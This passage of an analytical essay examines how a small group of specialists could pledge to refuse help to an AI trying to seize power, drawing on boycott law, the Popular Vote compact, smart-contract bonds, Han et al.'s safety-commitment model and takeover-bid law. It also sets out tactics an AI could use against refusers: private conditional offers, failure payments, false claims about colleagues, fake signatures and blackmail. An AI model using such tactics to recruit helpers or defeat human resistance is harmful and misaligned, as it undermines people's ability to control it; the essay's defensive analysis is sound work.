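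People who refuse for political reasons have more protection. In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white-owned shops to demand equal treatment. The shopkeepers sued for their losses, but in 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected the peaceful parts of the boycott. In 1990 the Court ruled against about a hundred lawyers in Washington who defended poor people at the government's expense and had refused new cases until their fees went up. The difference was that the lawyers stood to make money from their refusal, even if their cause was good.

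The specialists are closer to the boycotters in Mississippi, since they give up money by refusing. The case against them would be weaker still if helping the AI were itself a crime, because an agreement not to commit a crime hardly restrains lawful trade. The danger comes from false alarms, because if the judges wrongly declared a commercial AI misaligned, the company that sold it would lose business and have a reason to sue. Independent contractors and rival data-centre firms would be more exposed than ten employees of the same company, who don't compete with one another as businesses.

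Signers could ask for legal protection beforehand. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. The Justice Department lets companies ask whether it would challenge a plan, although its answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. Either route would take time, which is another reason to draw up the pledge well before an AI tries to take power.

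### A pledge among states

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a threshold pledge that some American states have written into law. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the presidential candidate who wins that state. The compact's members promise to give theirs to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once they have at least 270 of the country's 538 electors between them, which is enough to elect a president. When Maine joined in April 2024, the members were 17 states and the District of Columbia, with 209 electors in total.

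A member will be most tempted to break this promise when its own voters have chosen the candidate who lost nationwide. The compact therefore requires states to decide whether to stay before they know who will win. It takes effect for an election only if its members together have at least 270 electors on 20 July of that year. A state that withdraws between then and the inauguration the following January remains bound until the new president has qualified for office.

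The specialists could copy this rule by letting people withdraw until signing closes, but not afterwards. That wouldn't make them obey, and it is unclear what would make the states obey either. The compact sets no fine for breaking it, so someone would have to get a court order in the few weeks between the election in November and the electors' vote in December. Supporters argue that compacts bind states as contracts do, while opponents argue that this one needs the consent of Congress. No court has had to enforce the compact, because it has never taken effect.

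### Contracts that collect the bond themselves

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep, so no single bank or official can stop a payment. If the specialists put their bonds into a smart contract, they wouldn't need to trust a custodian.

But the program can't detect whether a specialist has secretly given the AI a password. It has to rely on someone to report the breach, whom programmers call an oracle. If the program took a bond when three of the five judges reported a breach, the AI could protect its helpers by silencing three judges. It could also corrupt three and take the bonds of people who had kept their word. The signers would be trusting the judges instead of a custodian, which may be an improvement, but the AI could still attack the judges.

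The signers also have to choose what the program does with the bonds if no report arrives. If it returned them, the AI could protect its helpers from losing their bonds just by silencing the judges. Keeping the bonds would mean that silencing the judges punished loyal signers as heavily as helpers, so the bond would no longer give anyone a reason to refuse.

Some breaches produce their own proof. People who help to run the Ethereum blockchain put up a deposit, and lose part of it if they sign two conflicting versions of the record. The two signatures are the proof, so nobody has to judge what happened. A refusal pledge could work like this for an act that requires a digital signature, such as approving a change to the AI's safeguards. Anyone who broke the pledge would then lose their bond almost immediately. This method wouldn't catch a specialist who gave advice or let a stranger into the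 building.

Programs also have flaws. In 2016 an attacker found one in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and took about a third of its money. Most of the network then agreed to rewrite Ethereum's transaction record to reverse the theft. Signers facing an AI that was good at hacking couldn't assume they would have time to do the same. Because the record is public, the AI might also trace the deposits to the people who made them.

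### Reputation and lost access

The boycott in Mississippi relied on reputation. Volunteers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of black customers who went in, and organisers read the names aloud at meetings. The Supreme Court protected this as well, though not the violence that some boycotters used.

Shame can hurt as soon as people hear about a breach, but much of the harm from a bad reputation comes later, when nobody will hire or trust the person who broke the pledge. Suppose a specialist would lose 25 this way, but only if the refusers won. That is more than the 20 she could gain by free riding, so it deters her when she expects the refusal to succeed, but not when she expects it to fail. She still needs a bond above 50, because after an AI victory, having helped early might even count in her favour. An AI could also accuse so many loyal signers that nobody knew which accusations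 to believe.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied a penalty that takes effect sooner. In their model, two developers race to build a powerful AI. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A reckless one skips them and moves faster, at speed *s*, but may cause a disaster and lose everything. Before the race, they can promise each other to be careful. This is a two-party assurance contract, because the promise binds only if both make it.

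If one of them then cheats, the other can slow it down, though doing so also slows the punisher somewhat. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which an outside institution punishes the cheat. They simulated a population of developers who tended to copy whichever strategy was doing well.

The promise matters most when both developers would be better off careful but each is tempted to be reckless. In the model, this happens when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of a reckless developer. If *s* is 1.5, the range is 33 to 78 per cent. When punishing did little harm to the punisher, developers who made the promise, kept it and punished cheats came to dominate the lower part of this range. At higher risks, most developers were careful without promising anything. When punishing did the punisher a lot of harm, some cheats survived.

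Punishment slows the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the punisher. The punisher may slow only from 1 to 0.7, which leaves it faster than the cheat, or it may stop completely. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a way to punish that slows the punisher less.

This is more promising than a fine after the race, because the punishment makes the cheat less likely to win. The specialists could get the same effect by having their employer cancel a helper's access as soon as they learned of the breach. A bond only makes helping less attractive. Cancelling her access would also stop her from helping the AI, unless she had already handed over a password.

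The model has easier conditions than the specialists would face. In the model, each developer can always tell when the other has cheated, the institution can't be bribed, and people learn by watching many races, whereas an AI might need to take power only once. Han and colleagues expect the same general results with more than two developers, but they leave promises among larger groups to future work. They also assume that ordinary contracts could hold developers to their promises, but the lawsuits over lenders and AI companies make that less certain.

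### A legal duty not to help

Parliaments could make the refusal compulsory. The law Amodei has asked for would mainly bind companies, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes an international treaty with "do-not-assist" duties that also apply to people. Citizens of member countries couldn't fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research towards superintelligence anywhere. Researchers who broke the rule would risk arrest even if they moved outside the treaty countries. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and pay for former AI developers to move into safer research.

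The proposal aims to stop people from building superintelligence, but a similar duty could forbid the specialists from helping one that already exists. Nobody would have to sign up for it, so there would be no threshold to reach. Some of the help an AI would need, such as unauthorised access to computers, is already a crime.

However, a prison sentence that depends on the government surviving is another late bond. It should deter people who expect the AI to lose, but it won't stop a cascade among people who expect it to win. An arrest is more useful, because a specialist in custody can't easily help the AI. Moving developers into other jobs also takes effect early, and it makes them more expensive for the AI to hire.

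The law could also make it harder for the AI's helpers to trust each other. The American government already does this to companies that fix prices, by letting the first one to confess escape prosecution. The AI needs four of the ten specialists. If the first to report its offer received immunity and a reward, each of the four would have to wonder whether another had already gone to the police. The reward would have to arrive quickly and be worth more than the AI was paying, and the specialists would need to report to police whom the AI hadn't already won over.

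## Could an AI use conditional offers against the refusers?

Yes, an AI could do this, because a threshold pledge works for any cause. Someone who is afraid of being the only person to help an AI can promise to help only if others do. In company takeovers, bidders have used conditional offers to pressure shareholders into selling when most would rather not. Lawmakers have found a fairly good remedy, but it would be hard to apply to an AI.

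### "Only if four of you agree"

Suppose a court will impose a fine of 60 on anyone who helps the AI, but can collect it only if the AI loses. A specialist who helps while at least seven others refuse now ends up with 60 after the fine, when refusing would have given her 100, so helping on her own is risky.

The AI can remove that risk by telling each of the ten, in private, that she only has to help if at least four of them agree to. If fewer agree, nobody helps, the AI pays nothing, and the names stay secret. Four helpers would leave six refusers, and stopping the AI takes seven.

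| How many of the other nine agree | She agrees | She declines |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly three | 20 | 100 |
| Four or more | 20 | −30 |

Agreeing hurts her only if exactly three others agree, because she then becomes the fourth helper the AI needs. If four or more others agree, the AI wins anyway and she is 50 better off by agreeing. If she thinks the others will each agree independently with the same probability, she should agree when that probability is above about 0.37. Without the condition, the threshold would be about 0.41.

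That difference is modest, but the condition also lets her treat agreeing as insurance. She hopes the AI will lose and expects her promise never to matter, but she wants to be safe if it wins. If four people think like this, the AI gets its helpers even though all four wanted it to fail.

The refusers also get less warning, because under a conditional offer all four start helping at once. When people defect one at a time, an employer can cancel the first helper's access while there are still enough refusers.

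An AI could also copy Tabarrok's failure payment and give 5 to everyone who agrees, even if fewer than four do. "Nobody agrees" is then no longer an equilibrium, because a specialist who expects no one else to agree can collect 5 for nothing. Two equilibria remain. In one, exactly three people agree, take their 5 and leave the AI one helper short. In the other, all ten agree. The first is precarious, because the AI would win if one more person agreed by mistake.

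### Selling because others will sell

In a tender offer, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders at a stated price. The bidder can make the offer conditional on enough shareholders tendering (offering to sell) their shares. If too few do, the bidder returns the shares.

A bidder can add pressure by paying less to people who don't sell in time. Suppose a shareholder thinks her shares are worth $60 each if the company stays independent. The bidder offers $54 for every share tendered by the deadline. If it gains control, it will make the remaining shareholders sell for $40.

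| | She tenders | She holds out |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails whatever she does | $60 | $60 |
| Her shares decide the result | $54 | $60 |
| The bid succeeds whatever she does | $54 | $40 |

A shareholder loses $6 a share by tendering if her shares are decisive, and gains $14 if the bid would have succeeded without them. In a company with thousands of shareholders, hers are almost certainly not decisive. So everyone tenders, and they all get $54 for shares they value at $60.

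Prentice, in *Front-End Loaded, Two-Tiered Tender Offers*, ranks offers of this type among the most powerful tactics in 1980s takeover contests. In April 1985 Mesa, which owned about 13 per cent of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37 per cent. It planned to give the remaining shareholders securities that it also valued at $54, but Unocal's directors thought these were junk bonds worth far less. Unocal's bankers valued the company at more than $60 a share.

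If every other shareholder had tendered, Mesa would have bought about 43 per cent of each person's shares for cash and exchanged the rest for the securities. If the securities had been worth $40 a share, shareholders would have received an average of about $46 a share. In *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court described such offers as "designed to stampede shareholders" into selling, even at an inadequate price.

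Unocal had responded with its own conditional offer. If Mesa got its 37 per cent, Unocal would buy the other shareholders' remaining shares for debt with a face value of $72 a share. Anyone who expected Mesa to win would do better by not selling to Mesa. Shareholders worried that if nobody sold to Mesa, neither company would buy any shares, so Unocal agreed to buy some unconditionally. The court allowed Unocal to exclude Mesa from its offer.

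### Voting separately from selling

Bebchuk (2002), in *The Case Against Board Veto in Corporate Takeovers*, argues that banning the most obviously coercive bids would not be enough. He considers a bidder who offers $100 a share now and, if the bid succeeds, will buy out the remaining shareholders at the same price four months later. To a shareholder who discounts future money at 6 per cent a year, the later payment is worth $98 today. That $2 difference can still lead her to sell now, because the bid is much more likely to succeed without her than to depend on her. Adding interest to the later payment wouldn't solve this, since shareholders discount the future at different rates.

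When a shareholder sells her shares to a bidder, she also helps the takeover succeed, whether or not she wants it to. Bebchuk would let her say separately whether she wants the takeover to happen and whether she wants to sell if it does. The bidder could go ahead only if a majority voted for the takeover, and would then have to give every shareholder the same chance to sell, however they had voted. In the example, a shareholder could vote against the bid and still get $54 if it passed. She would lose nothing by voting no, so the bid would fail if most shareholders thought the company was worth $60.

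Israel adopted a version of this after a proposal by Bebchuk and the legal scholar Uriel Procaccia. Under the *Israel Companies Law*, certain bids for control need the agreement of a majority of the shareholders who state a position. Those who opposed the bid or said nothing then have four more days to sell on the same terms. Shares bought in breach of the rules carry no rights while the buyer holds them. Sheffer and Blumenthal (2025) confirm in *Energy and Infrastructure M&A 2025* that these bids still need approval from a majority of shareholders with no personal interest in the deal. A Bahraini rule, *Offer for between 30% and 50%*, has a similar effect because it gives shareholders a separate box on the form for approving the bid.

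Instead of a separate vote, Canada requires a bidder to get tenders for more than half of the shares it doesn't already control, and then to keep the offer open for at least ten more days (Canadian Securities Administrators, *Amendments to Take-Over Bid Regime*, 2016). So a reluctant shareholder can wait to see whether a majority sells, and get the same price if it does. The *CSA Notice and Request for Comment* (2015) called this "comparable to a vote on the bid". The regulators later accepted that the rule would give large shareholders more power to block a bid.

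Bebchuk notes that most US states have laws that stop someone who buys a large block of shares from voting with them until the other shareholders approve. Many companies also have a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive to buy more than about 10 to 20 per cent of the shares without the board's consent. A hostile bidder therefore has to win a vote to replace the board first. But a body set up to protect people from pressure may end up protecting itself, since a board can use the pill to delay a bid that most shareholders want.

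### When holding out defeats a good offer

Shareholders can also make the opposite mistake. *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed that a bid can fail even though it would benefit everyone. Suppose the company is worth $60 a share under its present managers and would be worth $80 under the bidder, who offers $70. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed will keep her shares, because they will soon be worth $80. If everyone does the same, the bid fails and they all miss out on a gain of $10 a share. The bidder could offer $80, but would then make no profit.

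*Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that a bid like the one at $70 can sometimes succeed when the outcome is uncertain. Grossman and Hart considered letting a company's charter deny holdouts some of the improvement. This would help good bids but also bring back the pressure to accept bad ones. Bebchuk and Hart (2001), in *Takeover Bids vs. Proxy Fights in Contests for Corporate Control*, argue that letting shareholders vote on an offer works better than either votes or offers alone.

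The specialists are under pressure to accept because refusers do worse than helpers if the AI wins. If an AI's success would benefit refusers as much as helpers, people might refuse for Grossman and Hart's reason, and a good project could fail for lack of help. Even a well-meaning AI might therefore reserve some reward for its helpers, so a threat to make refusers worse off than they are now is a much clearer warning sign than such a reward.

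### A remedy for the specialists

Bebchuk's rule would protect the specialists if the AI obeyed it. They would vote on whether to help the AI, and if a majority said yes, the AI would have to treat everyone as well as it treated its helpers. Each would vote no, because she prefers 100 to 20 and would still get 20 if she were outvoted. But the AI has no reason to accept this rule, since its threat to refusers is what makes the offer attractive. The rule would also be harder to enforce than it is for shares, because a court can cancel the voting rights of illegally bought shares, but a stolen password works until somebody changes it.

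The specialists could still hold a secret ballot on whether they wanted the AI to win. If all ten voted no, each would know that any colleague who accepted the offer was acting out of greed or fear, not sympathy for the AI. That should make each of them somewhat more confident that the others will refuse, though people who vote no can still accept the offer as insurance.

A funder could instead insure the refusers, as Unocal's defence suggests, by depositing money with a custodian who would pay 55 to every refuser as soon as the judges confirmed that a fourth person had helped. A refuser would then get 25 if the AI won, compared with 20 for a helper, so nobody would need to help as a precaution. The payments would total at most 330, and the custodian would never have to make them if the insurance worked. But the payments would have to reach people before the AI could seize the money, and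 a specialist who helped in secret could also claim one.

Shareholders also have advantages that the specialists lack. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled 39 days after Mesa made its bid, and both companies obeyed the courts throughout. Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026) explains that British takeover rules require bidders to treat shareholders of the same class equally and give them enough information to decide. An AI could make each specialist a different offer and falsely tell her that five of her colleagues had already accepted. If the specialists all agreed to show each other every offer, this lie would be much harder to keep up.

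Shares also have a price, so a court can order compensation for someone who sold too cheaply, but nobody could compensate the specialists for living under an AI that had taken power. A bidder whose offer fails returns the shares, whereas an AI whose offer failed could keep a record of everyone who had agreed to help it and blackmail them. Agreeing is therefore riskier than the AI's promise of secrecy suggests, and the specialists should know this before any offer arrives.

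### When the tally stops moving

The AI can make its offers privately, so few people will notice if they fail. If a refusal pledge with a public tally fails, everyone can see it, and people who weren't thinking of helping the AI may then conclude that few others are resisting.

For example, a specialist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her nine colleagues are mostly willing to refuse. She expects each of them to sign in the first week with a probability of 0.5 if the group is mostly willing and 0.2 if it isn't. If only two of them have signed after a week, she should lower the chance that the group is mostly willing to about 19 per cent.

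She may be reading too much into the tally. If willing people fear being on a list, each might have only a 0.3 probability of signing in the first week. Two signatures should then lower her estimate only to 47 per cent. In 1967, too, far more people burned their draft cards than the pledges had suggested.

An AI's supporters could exploit this by launching a refusal pledge themselves, with an impossible target and hardly any publicity, so that everyone would see it fail.

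The organiser could hide the tally until it reaches four signatures, but people can still draw conclusions from its absence. In the first version of the example, a specialist who sees no tally after a week knows that at most three people have signed, and her estimate still falls to about 22 per cent. It is safer to publish nothing until signing closes, and to close it soon. But then frightened people never see the early signatures that might have encouraged them, and if the pledge fails, they can't tell whether it had two signatures or eight. The organiser could learn the total privately and try again with a lower threshold if it was close.

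### Signatures that aren't real

A false signature may belong to somebody who doesn't exist, or to a real person who is working for the AI. Either can make a pledge seem to reach its threshold when it hasn't, which is worse than an open failure. If a pledge with K = 9 gets nine signatures and three are false, only six people refuse, so the AI wins and each of the six loses 30. If the pledge had lapsed, they could have taken the AI's 20 instead.

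Setting K at nine when seven refusals are enough allows for two false signatures, but that margin also has to cover people who break their word. If each of the nine signatures has a 10 per cent chance of being false, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least seven are genuine. If each genuine signer also has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, there is only a 76 per cent chance that at least seven people refuse.

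False signers can do more damage by leaving. If three of them publicly renounced the pledge on the same day, they could start a cascade of withdrawals among people who had intended to keep their word. Organisers may also be tempted to invent a few early signatures to encourage others to sign. This might work, but it would deceive people into joining a dangerous refusal, and if it came out, nobody would trust the tally again.

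The ten specialists could prevent invented signatures by signing in front of the escrow agent. This is harder with thousands of signers, and the AI would have good reason to steal a list of verified names. An organiser could instead check a random sample. If 200 of 1,000 signatures belonged to people who didn't exist, a random check of 20 signatures would find at least one false one about 99 per cent of the time, and would expose only 20 identities to the checkers. The organiser could then raise the threshold to allow for the false signatures.

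Cryptography can also let a person prove that she belongs to a group without revealing which member she is. That works well in a large group, but if nine of ten specialists have signed, the AI can guess that any one of them has probably signed.

Checking identities doesn't reveal whether a real person is sincere. Asking signers to deposit a bond makes it more expensive to sign insincerely, but an AI with enough money could pay the bonds for its supporters.

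The AI has the same problem with its own count. A specialist working with the judges could agree to help and then do nothing. If she were one of only four who agreed, the AI would have three real helpers and seven refusers, and its bid would fail. The judges would have to record her plan beforehand, because otherwise any real helper who got caught could claim to have been pretending.
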